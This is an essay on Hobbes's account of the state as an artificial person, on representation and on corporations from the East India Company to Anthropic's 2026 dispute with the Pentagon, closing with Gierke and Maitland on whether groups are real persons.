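Modern theorists count Hobbes among the chief enemies of metaphor because he condemned it as an abuse of speech (Musolff, 2011), so it would be odd for him to open his main book, *Leviathan*, with a mere figure of speech. *Automata in the Political Thought of Thomas Hobbes* (Bhorat, 2019) argues that the automaton is more than a figure of speech. In the preface to *De Cive*, an earlier book, Hobbes had proposed to study the state like an automatic clock, by examining the material, shape and motion of each part separately. He also knew real automata. In 1646 he was writing letters from the palace of Saint-Germain-en-Laye, whose gardens had contained water-driven figures, including a Perseus who rescued Andromeda from a monster. The artist now credited with the frontispiece of *Leviathan* had engraved these figures.

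Hobbes did not believe anything could move itself, which Bhorat acknowledges is a difficulty for the literal reading. In *De Corpore*, his book on physics, Hobbes held that a body moves only when another moving body touches it. In a reply to Bishop John Bramhall, he wrote that the ancients called motions automatic when they could not see the cause. Bhorat concludes that the state needs an outside architect to set it going, and that Hobbes was offering himself for that role. Bhorat also thinks the machine exists to lead people from fear to a love of knowledge. Hobbes did want subjects to understand causes, but he relies much more on punishment to explain what keeps them obedient.

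Other evidence suggests that Hobbes did not mean the machine literally. He once wrote that the body politic "is a fictitious body", and Douglass (2014), in *The Body Politic "is a fictitious body"*, argues that a central purpose of Hobbes's political philosophy was to impress this fiction on his readers' imaginations. The anatomy is also inconsistent, which would make it hard to use as a design for a machine. The nerves are reward and punishment in the introduction, provincial governors in chapter 23, and reward and punishment again in chapter 29.

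Hobbes seems to have been more serious about the state's motion than about matching its parts to bodily organs. He thought that a state consists of people whose hopes and fears push them into regular movement, and that one could take it apart in thought to see what pushes what. Prokhovnik points out that he portrays Leviathan as both a mechanism and an organism. Hobbes saw little tension in this, because he thought living bodies worked by springs and strings too.

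### Strength and intelligence

Hobbes claims only that the artificial man has "greater stature and strength than the natural." Elsewhere in *Leviathan*, he calls the power of a state the greatest of human powers because it combines the powers of most people and puts them at the disposal of one will. He makes no similar claim about their wisdom, although recent writers have likened the artificial man to a robot or an algorithm, which suggests something clever.

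The artificial man has a memory, a reason, an eye and an ear. Its spies and petitions bring in more information than any private person could collect, and its laws can hold lessons from people long dead. But its judgement comes from the sovereign. Hobbes argues that a crowd in which everyone follows their own opinion wastes its strength, so in the covenant the subjects submit "their judgements to his judgement", meaning the sovereign's. The sovereign may be an assembly, which decides by majority vote. If it is one man, the state decides as well or as badly as he does, and no counsellor has the authority to overrule him.

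## Hobbes's state as a person: authority, representation and fiction

The picture of the state as a machine can explain how a king's officers collect the money to repay his loan, but not why anyone other than the king owes the debt. Hobbes turns to that question in chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, just before the chapters on the state. The chapter is a short account of acting in other people's names, and scholars still disagree about what it implies.

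### Masks

Brito Vieira and Runciman (2008), in *Representation*, trace the Latin word *persona* to the theatre, where actors wore masks of clay, wood or bark. Roman lawyers had other words for someone who represented another person in a lawsuit, among them *actor*, *procurator* and *tutor*. Hobbes combines the legal and theatrical meanings. He says a person is the same as an actor, whether in a play or in ordinary life.

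Hobbes defines a person as someone whose words or actions count either as his own or as representing those of another man or thing, "whether Truly or by Fiction". He is a natural person when they count as his own and an artificial person when they represent another's. The same lawyer is thus a natural person when buying a loaf of bread and an artificial person when speaking for a client in court.

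Being a person in this sense is more like playing a part than having a soul, so one human being can be several persons. Hobbes cites Cicero, who wrote that he bore three persons at once: his own, his opponent's and the judge's.

### The agent in Amsterdam

In Hobbes's terms, an actor performs an action on someone else's behalf, and an author owns that action. He means "owns" fairly literally, because he compares owning an action to owning goods. Authority is the right to do something, and an actor gets it from whoever originally had that right. Skinner (1999), in *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, suggests that the idea came from the Digest, which made the owners of ships and shops liable for what their captains and managers did.

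Suppose a London merchant sends an agent to Amsterdam with a written commission to borrow up to £500 to buy a cargo of timber. The agent shows the commission to a banker and borrows £500. The merchant is the author of the loan and owes the money as if she had signed for it herself. The agent owes nothing, even though he chose the banker and negotiated the interest rate.

The agent then borrows another £300 from a second lender, falsely claiming that the merchant has approved it. Hobbes holds that a covenant binds only its author, so the merchant owes none of the £300. Anyone who deals with an agent without knowing how far his authority goes does so at his own risk. But the lender can still pursue the agent, who is the covenant's only author because he made up the merchant's approval.

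A third, more careful lender promises the agent £200, then asks to see the commission, and the agent has nothing to show him. Hobbes releases this lender from his promise because he was relying on an assurance from the merchant that never came, so nobody owes anything. If the lender had known from the start that he would get only the agent's word, the covenant would be valid, and the agent would have made himself its author.

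These rules are sensible for loans, but Hobbes applies the same reasoning to wrongdoing. Suppose an author orders something against the law of nature, Hobbes's term for the moral rules that people can work out by reason as necessary for peace. If the actor has already promised to obey, only the author breaks that law by having the order carried out. The actor would break it by refusing, since he would be going back on his promise. A magistrate who evicts an innocent family on the sovereign's orders would therefore be no more responsible than the agent who signed for the timber loan.

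The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected to a milder case, in which a master orders a servant to give money to a stranger. Feinberg said that the financial result is the same as if the master had paid in person, but the master did not act. Skinner replies that Hobbes only needs the master to be answerable for the payment as if he had made it. That is enough for the payment, but for the eviction Hobbes also needs the magistrate *not* to be answerable. This does not follow, because the sovereign and the magistrate could both be to blame.

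### Bridges, children and idols

Some things can have a representative but cannot appoint one. Hobbes's examples include a church, a hospital and a bridge, which can be represented by a rector, a master and an overseer respectively. The bridge's owner or governor authorises the overseer to look after it. If the overseer then hires a mason to repair an arch, he acts in the bridge's name on that authority. In *De Homine*, his 1658 book on human nature, Hobbes wrote that an inanimate thing can own possessions and go to law. His account could therefore readily accommodate New Zealand's law recognising Mount Taranaki as a legal person.

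Children and people who have lost their reason may have guardians. They cannot authorize what their guardians do while they lack reason, though Hobbes seems to allow that they can do so later if they come to judge it reasonable. Sane adults could be in a similar position. In Hobbes's state the father or master represents the household. Skinner points out that servants, about a fifth of the adult men in England at the time, therefore could not act for themselves where their master chose to act for them.

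Hobbes's oddest example is an idol. He says that an idol is nothing, yet pagan gods owned land and goods, which state officers managed in their names.

Hobbes insists that nobody could represent a bridge, a pagan god or a child before there was a civil government. A bridge's overseer needs an owner to appoint him, and Hobbes thinks nobody has property that others must respect until a state enforces it. The pagan priests got their authority directly from the state. A guardian gets his from whoever has the right to govern the child, and Hobbes says that nobody has such rights over other people outside the state. Later in *Leviathan* he contradicts this by giving a mother dominion over her infant even where there is no state.

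### One voice out of many

Hobbes next explains how a crowd can become one person. Suppose a shipwreck leaves three hundred strangers on an island. If some of them build a wall and others pull it down, it would be wrong to say that "the islanders" did either. They become one person when each of them agrees to have the same representative, even if they agree about nothing else. Hobbes says that "the Unity of the Representer, not the Unity of the Represented" makes the person one. Each islander becomes an author of whatever the representative does or, if they have set limits, of whatever the representative does within those limits.

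The representative may be an assembly, in which case the majority speaks for all. Hobbes's reason is that opposing votes cancel out. If seven members vote against the wall and four vote for it, four of the noes cancel the four ayes, and the remaining three noes are the assembly's only voice. An assembly with an even number of members may tie and have no voice, although a tied vote at a trial acquits the accused, because failing to condemn him acquits him. Hobbes denies that an assembly is a representative if every member has a veto, and he thinks such an assembly is especially unfit to govern in wartime.

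Counting votes can establish what an assembly has decided, but it doesn't explain what makes the assembly one person. By Hobbes's principle, the assembly should need a representative of its own, and Skinner notes that Hobbes never explains who that would be.

Hobbes was arguing against writers who thought a nation could act as one without a ruler. During the French wars of religion, some defenders of resistance had described the people as a corporate body that had contracted with its king. Henry Parker, the English pamphleteer, concluded that a king was greater than any one of his subjects but less than all of them together. Hobbes replies that if "all together" means each of them, the claim is absurd, because Parker admits that the king is greater than each. If it means all of them as one person, then the sovereign bears that person, and the people's power is the same as the sovereign's.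 Hobbes concludes that the people cannot call the king to account, because without him they are only a great many individuals.

Medieval lawyers had mostly assumed that a town existed before anyone spoke for it in court. Hobbes denies that the state exists before it has a sovereign. Without one, he says, it is "but a word, without substance".

### What kind of person the state is

Hobbes never says plainly which kind of person the state is. Simendić points out, in *Persona Civitatis and Thomas Hobbes's Definition of a Commonwealth* (2018), that *Leviathan* compares the state to an artificial man but never calls it an artificial person or a fictitious one. Chapter 16 defines an artificial person as a representative, such as a lawyer in court, which would make the sovereign an artificial person and leave the state unclassified.

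Skinner therefore relied in 1999 on Hobbes's later books. *De Homine* defines a person as someone to whom people attribute words and actions, which describes the client better than the lawyer. Skinner concluded that the state is what he called a purely artificial person, one that can act only through a representative and cannot appoint that representative itself. He denied that it is a fictitious person, such as Agamemnon in a play. When an actor playing Agamemnon gives an order, nobody has really given it. But when the overseer of a bridge hires a mason, the bridge truly has hired one, and when a sovereign declares war, the state truly is at war.

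This captures something important about states, but it is an awkward reading of Hobbes. In chapter 16, Hobbes introduces the bridge and the hospital as things that people can represent "by Fiction", a phrase Skinner has to call misleading. *De Homine* doesn't support his reading either, since Hobbes's Latin word there for a person whose words and actions are someone else's is *fictitia*.

Runciman argued in *What kind of person is Hobbes's state?* (2000) that the state is a person by fiction. On his reading, an action truly belongs to those who authorised it, and belongs only by fiction to something that could not have authorised it. A bridge, for example, cannot authorise its overseer, so the overseer's actions belong to it by fiction. The same is true of the state, which could not have authorised its sovereign because it could not act until it had one. Runciman added that being fictional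 in this sense does not stop the state from being a person in the real world.

Skinner later adopted this view. In *Hobbes and the Concept of the State*, Skinner (2018) describes a sovereign as someone authorised to represent the person "by Fiction" of the state. The two had never disagreed much, since both thought that a state cannot act by itself and that what its sovereign does in its name has real consequences.

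Brito Vieira, in *Making Up and Making Real*, argues that for Hobbes a fiction is a way of treating one thing as if it were another, and that doing so can change what people do. Hobbes calls the future "but a fiction of the mind", yet people still store grain for the winter. She thinks the state lasts in a similar way, because subjects keep acting as if they had all made a covenant with one another. Hobbes himself says only that it is *as if* every man had said the words of the covenant. Her view fits his remark in *Behemoth* that power has no foundation but opinion.

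In *The two faces of personhood*, Fleming (2021) agrees with Runciman that the state is a person by fiction but thinks his argument is inconsistent. Runciman says that all persons are representatives, but also that the state is a person, though it represents nobody. Fleming resolves this by separating two meanings of "person". A person can be an actor, such as an estate agent, or someone whom an actor represents, such as the estate agent's client. The state is a person only in the second sense, and it cannot choose its own representative. Fleming compares it to a character in a play. He adds that if Hobbes recognised any corporate agents, they were assemblies rather than states.

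Johan Olsthoorn thinks the fictional reading is wrong about how the state is made. In *Leviathan Inc* (2021) he denies that a sovereign creates the state by representing it the way an overseer represents a bridge. Hobbes says nobody can represent a bridge until there is a government. If the state were created by the same kind of representation, a state would already have to exist.

Olsthoorn avoids the circle by saying that the sovereign represents both the individual subjects and the state. On the island, the representative acts for each of the three hundred people, each of whom has really authorised it. This involves no fiction and is enough to make them a single body that can speak and act. The representative then acts for this body as well. Olsthoorn accepts that this second step may involve fiction, because the body could not have authorised anybody. On his account, the state is a corporation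 made of its subjects and does not exist apart from them. He attributes some of the confusion to the English *Leviathan*, where the sovereign bears only the person of the state, a slip that Hobbes corrected in the Latin edition of 1668.

A defender of the fictional reading could reply that the state is a special case, because its authors are its subjects and they hand over the right to govern themselves, which they have without any law of property. Skinner argued along these lines in 1999, proposing that the multitude has dominion over the state because it brought the state into being, as a mother has dominion over her child. But Hobbes doesn't say this about the state, and he makes no exception for it in chapter 16. Olsthoorn has the better account of how a state begins.

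One could go further and drop the separate person altogether, although this conflicts with Hobbes's repeated statements that the covenant makes the subjects one person and that the sovereign bears that person. The state would then be only three hundred relationships between islanders and their representative. The sovereign would be using each subject's own rights on that subject's behalf, and could not do in the subjects' names what they had no right to do themselves. Hobbes gives people outside the state a right to do whatever they judge necessary to stay alive, which is very wide but might not cover cruelty for its own sake.

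### Whether the state can disagree with its ruler

If the state had a will of its own, subjects could complain that their ruler had misrepresented it. Parliament did something close to this in 1642, when it raised soldiers in the king's name to fight him. Hobbes held that a sovereign's natural and political capacities are different but cannot be separated. *On the person and office of the sovereign in Hobbes' Leviathan* (2019) traces this doctrine to Calvin's Case and argues that Hobbes included it partly to answer the Parliamentarians.

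Fleming takes the same view of the state's will in *Reply to Critics by Sean Fleming (5)*, quoting Hobbes's statement that "a Common-wealth hath no Will" except the will of whoever holds sovereign power. People can say that the state wants peace, but it cannot want peace while its sovereign wants war.

Rilla, in *On Sean Fleming*, disagrees with Fleming and calls the state a fictional agent. He argues that the sovereign holds an office, which can be performed well or badly, and that certain intentions come with the office whoever holds it. His best evidence is Hobbes's remark that when a sovereign carelessly grants a subject some liberty that would undermine sovereign power, "it is to be understood it was not his will". Rilla takes this to show that what the ruler wants as a man can differ from what he wants as the state. He also warns that if the state's will were only the king's, as in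 Fleming's reading, subjects might feel no connection to that will and disown what the state did.

Fleming replies that an actor can play Robin Hood badly without Robin Hood having a will of his own. The audience finds the performance unconvincing. Similarly, an overseer who sold off a bridge's stones would be representing the bridge badly, even though it has no will. If subjects feel no connection to the state, Hobbes's remedy is to remind them that they authorised the sovereign. Fleming also asks whom the state could be playing, if the state is the actor. It cannot be the people, because for Hobbes the people and the state are the same thing.

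Fleming seems right about the will, although the Robin Hood example does not quite cover the careless grant. A bad performance is still a performance, but Hobbes treats the grant as something the sovereign did not mean. Still, Hobbes writes of "his" will, meaning the sovereign's. He may only be giving a rule for interpreting a ruler's words, as a court might assume that someone who signed away a house by mistake did not intend to. Such a rule would not require the state to have intentions of its own.

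### Who answers for what it does

Hobbes argues that every subject is the author of everything the sovereign does, so anyone who complains of an injury from the sovereign "ought not to accuse any man but himselfe". On this account, a farmer ruined by a new tax is an author of that tax.

The London merchant limited what her agent could borrow, and she can call him home. Hobbes's subjects set no limit on the sovereign and cannot take their authority back. Skinner explains the difference by treating authorisation as a transfer. The subjects have handed over their right to govern themselves, so they may not interfere with how the sovereign uses it. But people don't usually answer for what others do with things they have handed over. If the merchant sells a horse, for example, she isn't liable for damage the buyer causes while riding it.

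The philosopher David Gauthier denied that authorisation is a transfer of right in Hobbes's usual sense, though Skinner quotes him and disagrees. If subjects only lend their right to the sovereign, it is easier to see why his acts are still theirs, but harder to see why they may not take the right back. Hobbes needs subjects to be answerable for the sovereign's acts and also unable to dismiss him. He makes the grant permanent because he thinks withdrawing it would bring back war. That may be a good reason for a subject to pay the sovereign's taxes, but it doesn't show that the subject imposed them.

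Fleming keeps Hobbes's account of representation but drops the requirement that authority be unanimous, unlimited and irrevocable. He and Rilla tested their disagreement on Argentina, where a military regime ruled from 1976 to 1983 and committed atrocities against its own citizens. The elected government that followed acknowledged these crimes as "state terrorism", and the state paid reparations, although the government could have said that the regime had no authority and that its crimes were therefore not Argentina's. Rilla thinks the state itself was culpable, because the regime's use of the state's resources and agencies showed an intention that belonged to the state.

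Fleming also attributes the atrocities to Argentina, which explains why it owed reparations, but he does not look for an intention in the state. He thinks enough Argentines probably accepted the regime as legitimate for it to count as authorised, though that does not make it a good government. If only decent governments could act for a state, he says, authoritarian states would never be responsible for anything. On either account, Argentine taxpayers pay the reparations, presumably including some of the people the regime had imprisoned.

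## Hobbes's warning about corporations, from trading companies to AI companies

Hobbes's account of how a crowd becomes one person applies to more than states. A town, a university or a trading company also has members who let someone speak for them, so every large country contains many artificial persons besides the state. Hobbes thought some of them were useful, and he devoted chapter 22 of *Leviathan* to how to keep them all under the sovereign.

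### Muscles and boils

In *Of Systems Subject, Politicall, and Private*, Hobbes calls any number of people joined in one interest or business a "system". A system is regular if it has a representative, so a crowd at a market is irregular because it has none. States are the only regular systems subject to no outside authority.

Some systems inside a state get their authority from the sovereign. Hobbes calls these bodies politic, or persons in law, and they include colonial councils, universities and companies of merchants. Private systems form without a charter. Some are lawful, such as a family, which the father represents, and others are unlawful, such as a corporation of beggars or thieves. Hobbes compares lawful systems to the body's muscles and unlawful ones to boils.

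A gathering can also become unlawful by growing. Hobbes allows a thousand people to join in a petition, but calls them a tumult if they all come to deliver it, because one or two could do so. He considers a gathering too large when the officers present could not suppress it, so the limit depends on how strong the state is rather than on a fixed number.

### What a charter allows

Hobbes argues that anyone who represents a subordinate body has limited power, because unlimited power to represent people is sovereignty. If a king let a mayor represent the townspeople in everything, the king would have given up governing the town, and the country would have two sovereigns. Hobbes assumes that no king means to do this. If a grant's wording seems to imply it, he treats the implication as a mistake, unless the king has plainly released the townspeople from being his subjects.

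The limits come from the body's letters patent, the sealed document in which the sovereign grants its powers, and from ordinary law where the letters don't cover a matter. Suppose a king charters a company to trade with Russia, and the company unlawfully seizes a Danish ship. If a single governor represents the company and ordered the seizure, the act is his alone. If an assembly of members voted for it by thirty to twenty, the assembly and the thirty have committed the offence. The twenty and any absent members are innocent. Hobbes therefore advises dissenters to have their protest recorded.

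The sovereign can fine the assembly if the money comes from a common fund in which the innocent members have no share. He can also dissolve it or cancel its letters. Hobbes calls this penalty "capitall" for such artificial bodies, which cannot be punished corporally.

Hobbes is harsher about debts than Ulpian, who held that members do not owe what their corporation owes. Hobbes thinks that if a company of merchants borrows £1,000 from an outsider, the outsider may demand the whole sum from any one member, because he knows nothing of the company's private rules and sees only individual borrowers. A member who lends the company money can claim only on its common stock, because he too is liable for the whole debt and would otherwise be demanding payment from himself. Modern company law reverses the rule about outsiders and generally limits shareholders' losses to what they invested.

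Hobbes argues that a company must go to the sovereign's courts to collect a debt from one of its own members. The company is only the member's fellow subject, and if it could seize his goods itself, it would be judge in its own case.

### Two monopolies in one

Hobbes says that merchants, who can share a ship without a charter, incorporate because they want a "double Monopoly". When a sovereign incorporates a company for trade with a particular country, the company becomes the only buyer and the only seller, both at home and abroad.

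Suppose English merchants ship cloth to Russia and bring back furs. The prices below are invented, but they move in the directions Hobbes describes.

| Transaction | Many merchants | One company | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a bale of cloth in England | £10 | £8 | English weavers |
| Selling the cloth in Russia | £13 | £16 | Russian buyers |
| Buying a bundle of furs in Russia | £20 | £17 | Russian trappers |
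| Selling the furs in England | £24 | £30 | English buyers |

Before freight, the competing merchants make £3 on the cloth and £4 on the furs, while the company makes £8 and £13.

Hobbes had no objection to overcharging the Russians. He thought these companies would be very profitable for the state if the merchants acted as one body abroad and competed at home. They would still get £16 for the cloth in Russia, but bidding against one another in England might raise its price there to £13, so the weavers would receive much of what the Russians overpaid.

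Because merchants join such a company for their own gain, Hobbes also thinks every investor should be able to attend its assembly and see its accounts.

### Worms

Hobbes took part in many meetings of the Virginia Company between 1622 and 1624, held shares in it and helped to draft documents, as Hein Jessen (2012) recounts in *The State of the Company*. His employer, Lord Cavendish, was heavily involved in the company. Hobbes saw powerful members, some with anti-royalist leanings, fight for control of it. In 1624 a royal court annulled the company's charter, a penalty that Hobbes much later described as capital punishment for a corporation.

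Hobbes's best-known remark on corporations is in chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, where he lists their great number among the lesser diseases of a state. He says they are like "many lesser Common-wealths in the bowels of a greater" and compares them to worms in a man's entrails. In the same sentence he objects to any town big enough to raise and pay for a great army by itself.

Hein Jessen thinks that by "worms" Hobbes meant the great city corporations, above all London, which had backed Parliament in the civil war. The Latin edition, where the worms are a multitude of incorporated towns, supports this. Hoye (2024) devotes a chapter to *Leviathan* as an attack on the borough corporation. But Hobbes also calls merchant companies "corporations" in chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, and his reason for fearing towns would apply to any company with an army.

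Hobbes makes a separate complaint about monopolies in *Of Those Things that Weaken*, where he compares them to pleurisy, a painful inflammation around the lungs that he blamed on blood collecting in the wrong place. Monopolies and private tax collecting similarly cause a country's money to pile up in the hands of one person or a few. A company could do this harm without threatening anyone's sovereignty.

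Hobbes's third warning, in Chapter 22, is about private force. He says that a man who keeps more servants than his estate and lawful business require is guilty of faction, because the state already protects him.

### Whose company is it?

Scholars disagree about whose authority a chartered company acts on. In *Hobbes Meets the Modern Business Corporation* (2021), Claassen finds in Hobbes a version of the concession theory that leaves room for private initiative. The concession theory holds that corporations are legitimate because the state charters them for public purposes. Sean Fleming and Kubala also trace a company's authority to the state. They can point to Hobbes's statement that when a representative keeps to his letters, his act is the sovereign's act. If so, every subject is an author of what the company does, because every subject is an author of the sovereign's acts.

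On the rival reading, the members authorise the company's representative. The charter only permits them to do so and limits what he may do. Hobbes writes of merchants who "bind themselves up in one Corporation". In the Latin edition, acts within the charter belong to everyone who makes up the body, which seems to mean the members.

Hobbes's rules about debt favour this second reading. If a company's borrowing were wholly the sovereign's act, an unpaid lender could claim the money from the Treasury, but Hobbes holds the merchants liable. The sovereign still decides whether the company may exist, and both sides accept that he can dissolve it.

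### A company with an army

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. Hein Jessen notes that such companies could wage war on non-Christian rulers, make laws and build forts, and that some coined their own money. The historian Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the East India Company was already a government in the seventeenth century, when it ruled small settlements such as Madras and Bombay, and did not become one by accident when it conquered Bengal.

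The conquest changed the Company's scale. Its army won the battle of Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and its neighbouring provinces. By 1803, on a common estimate, it had about 260,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, roughly twice as many as the British army. Its Indian revenue was more than £13 million a year. By the 1850s it governed over half of India directly and dominated the princes who ruled the rest.

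The East India Company did what Hobbes feared a great town might do: it paid for a large army with revenue from its own territory. Hobbes also held that authority granted by one ruler counts only as private authority in another ruler's dominions. The Company's English charter was foreign in Bengal, so it governed there on the Mughal emperor's authority while also answering to the Crown in London.

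Yet the Company's army never threatened London. Its power over British politics came from money. By 1708 it had lent the state £3.2 million, and later in the century many members of Parliament held its stock. Hobbes's comparison of corporations to worms, which live off their host, fits this influence better than his comparison to lesser commonwealths.

Parliament took control of the East India Company and dissolved it over about a century. In 1772 the Company ran out of cash and asked for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and, in an act of 1773, began to supervise its government of India. An act of 1784 put its political and military business under a board that included ministers. Parliament ended most of its monopoly of the India trade in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833, but the Company continued to govern an empire. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled. After British forces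 put down the rebellion, Parliament transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown, and it dissolved what was left of the Company in 1874.

In *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman treat such companies as hybrids of business and government, to which European rulers delegated expansion they could not easily manage themselves. On this account, the Company was more like a contractor than a parasite, and the Crown knowingly gave it the powers that made it dangerous.

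Hobbes's remedy worked, partly because circumstances favored Parliament. The Company's directors and many of its shareholders lived within reach of the English courts, while its soldiers were months away by sea. Its charter came up for renewal every twenty years, and a cash crisis had given Parliament its first chance to intervene. A company that needed neither a new charter nor a loan would have been harder to control.

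### Anthropic and the Pentagon

No AI company has an army or collects taxes. But in 2026 the United States government declared one a danger to national security after the company refused to let the military use its software without restrictions.

The company was Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump White House, explains the background to Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. Anthropic signed a contract for classified work in June 2024, under the Biden administration. The contract barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that find and kill people without human involvement. The Trump administration kept those restrictions when it expanded the contract in July 2025, but later that year decided the terms were too onerous.

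Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events described in the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, directed his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Mounk says the government usually reserves this label for companies like Huawei, which he describes as effectively controlled by the Chinese state.

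Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal bases. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation. Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026) reports that she found the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. She also cited Hegseth's announcement that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. According to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, she held that the government had punished protected speech.

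The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on government supply-chain security (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

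### The case for a lesser commonwealth

A merchant who sells boots to an army has no say in where it marches, but Anthropic wanted a say in which lawful operations its product could serve. Hobbes considered it a disease of the state when private people judge good and evil for themselves. The merchant also can't change the boots after delivery. If the majority in Washington was right, an AI company keeps some control over what it has sold, so the state's soldiers may come to depend on a tool that someone else partly controls.

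Anthropic also has a constitution that its shareholders do not fully control. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board.

Unlike the merchant assembly, which every investor could attend, this arrangement looks more like Hobbes's state, in which people hand over what they have to a representative they cannot dismiss. The resemblance is limited because investors can sell their shares. The arrangement may serve the public if the trustees care more about safety than shareholders would. But a government that wanted the company to change course could not count on the shareholders for help.

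The state has also negotiated with these companies where it might have given them orders. On 29 September, four days after the Washington ruling, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An earlier executive order similarly relies on consent. Newsday reports that it lets the government examine the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release, if their developers agree.

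Hobbes held that states make leagues with one another because no power above them can enforce anything stronger, and that a league lasts only until one side has good reason to distrust the other. A voluntary accord between a president and six companies somewhat resembles such a league, even though a state ordinarily governs its subjects, including companies, by law.

### The case for ordinary subjects

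Anthropic took its dispute with the Pentagon to court. Hobbes allows for this in chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, where a subject in dispute with the sovereign over a debt or a service the sovereign demands may sue before the sovereign's own judges if he relies on an existing law. Anthropic also argues as a subject would. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company complains that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that American companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

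It is also unclear whether Anthropic disobeyed anyone. Hobbes leaves subjects free to buy, sell and make contracts wherever the law sets no rule, and no statute required the company to sell Claude for every lawful use. The government had twice signed contracts containing the terms it later rejected. If Congress had passed a law requiring the sale and Anthropic had still refused, the comparison with a lesser commonwealth would be much stronger.

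The government also had alternatives. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) records agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their systems on the military's classified networks. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the voluntary accord binding.

This description seems to fit AI companies in 2026 better. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to get rid of Claude, far less than the hundred years Parliament needed to get rid of the East India Company. The voluntary accord is weak evidence of independence, because a government may choose not to regulate companies for its own reasons, such as fear of falling behind other countries.

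But Hobbes's rule about crowds makes the limit depend on what the state's officers can handle, so a company can become dangerous without doing anything new. If the military came to rely on AI for work that its own staff could no longer do, and its few suppliers all insisted on the same conditions, an order to remove one supplier within 180 days would accomplish little. The conditions might be good ones. Mounk finds both government and private control of AI alarming, since a government with full control could watch everyone, and private owners would hold technology with huge consequences for national security. Ball would leave AI in private hands under fairly light regulation, and compares government ownership of it to government ownership of every bank, which would let the state see every payment.

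Hobbes would have sided with the government, but his remedy assumes that the sovereign can dissolve a company without crippling itself. Parliament could revisit the East India Company's powers whenever its charter ran out. An American company's charter normally has no end date, so lawmakers who want to renegotiate have to choose when to do so, preferably while the state can still manage without the company.

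## Are groups real persons? Gierke, Maitland and their critics

Parliament could dissolve the East India Company because the Crown had created it by charter. The first British trade unions had no charter, and workers kept forming them even when Parliament banned them. If a group can exist without the state's permission, it is harder to argue that only the state can make it a person. Lawyers in Germany and then Britain debated this question from the 1840s to the 1920s, and writers on AI have recently taken up their arguments.

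### Three theories of the corporation

The German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny gave the fiction theory its best-known modern form in 1840. He held that rights exist for the sake of human freedom, so only human beings are persons by nature. Lawyers may still pretend that a hospital is a person, so that it can own property. The strongest argument for this view is that a group seems to have no will beyond the wills of the people who act for it. When a hospital buys a field, its governors vote and its treasurer signs the deed. Once we have listed what each of them decided, the hospital seems to have made no further decision of its own.

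The concession theory holds that a corporation's personality comes from the state. Many lawyers held both this and the fiction theory. In his lecture *Moral Personality and Legal Personality* (1903), Maitland explained that if personality is a fiction, it is "the gift of the prince", because private people can't force their fictions on their neighbours. The argument is most persuasive about debts. Ten friends can agree among themselves that none of them will personally owe what their club owes, but the brewer who supplies the club hasn't agreed to this, and only someone with authority over him can make him accept it.

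Otto von Gierke, a historian of German law, rejected both theories. He thought an organised group was a real person with its own will, and that it acted through its officers as a human being acts through a hand. He regarded this as a social fact as well as a legal one, according to *Philanthropy, Law, and Associational Liberty*. Suppose a village has managed a common pasture for three hundred years, fining anyone who grazes too many sheep. It did this before any lawyer was involved, so a judge who treats the village as the owner seems to be recognising something that already exists.

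Savigny could have agreed that a village was old and well organised and still denied that it had a will. Gierke's comparison of groups to bodies doesn't help much here, because a club's treasurer, unlike a hand, can resign and join another club.

### Gierke against Hobbes

Gierke thought Hobbes had reduced the group to a collection of individuals and a ruler, because in Hobbes's theory people can act together only through their representative. Maitland read Hobbes the same way, writing that the personality of the body is "concentrated in and absorbed by" that of its head.

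This is a little unfair, since Hobbes distinguishes the state from the man who rules it, and Olsthoorn takes Hobbes's state to be a corporation of its subjects. But Gierke was right that such a corporation can do nothing its sovereign opposes.

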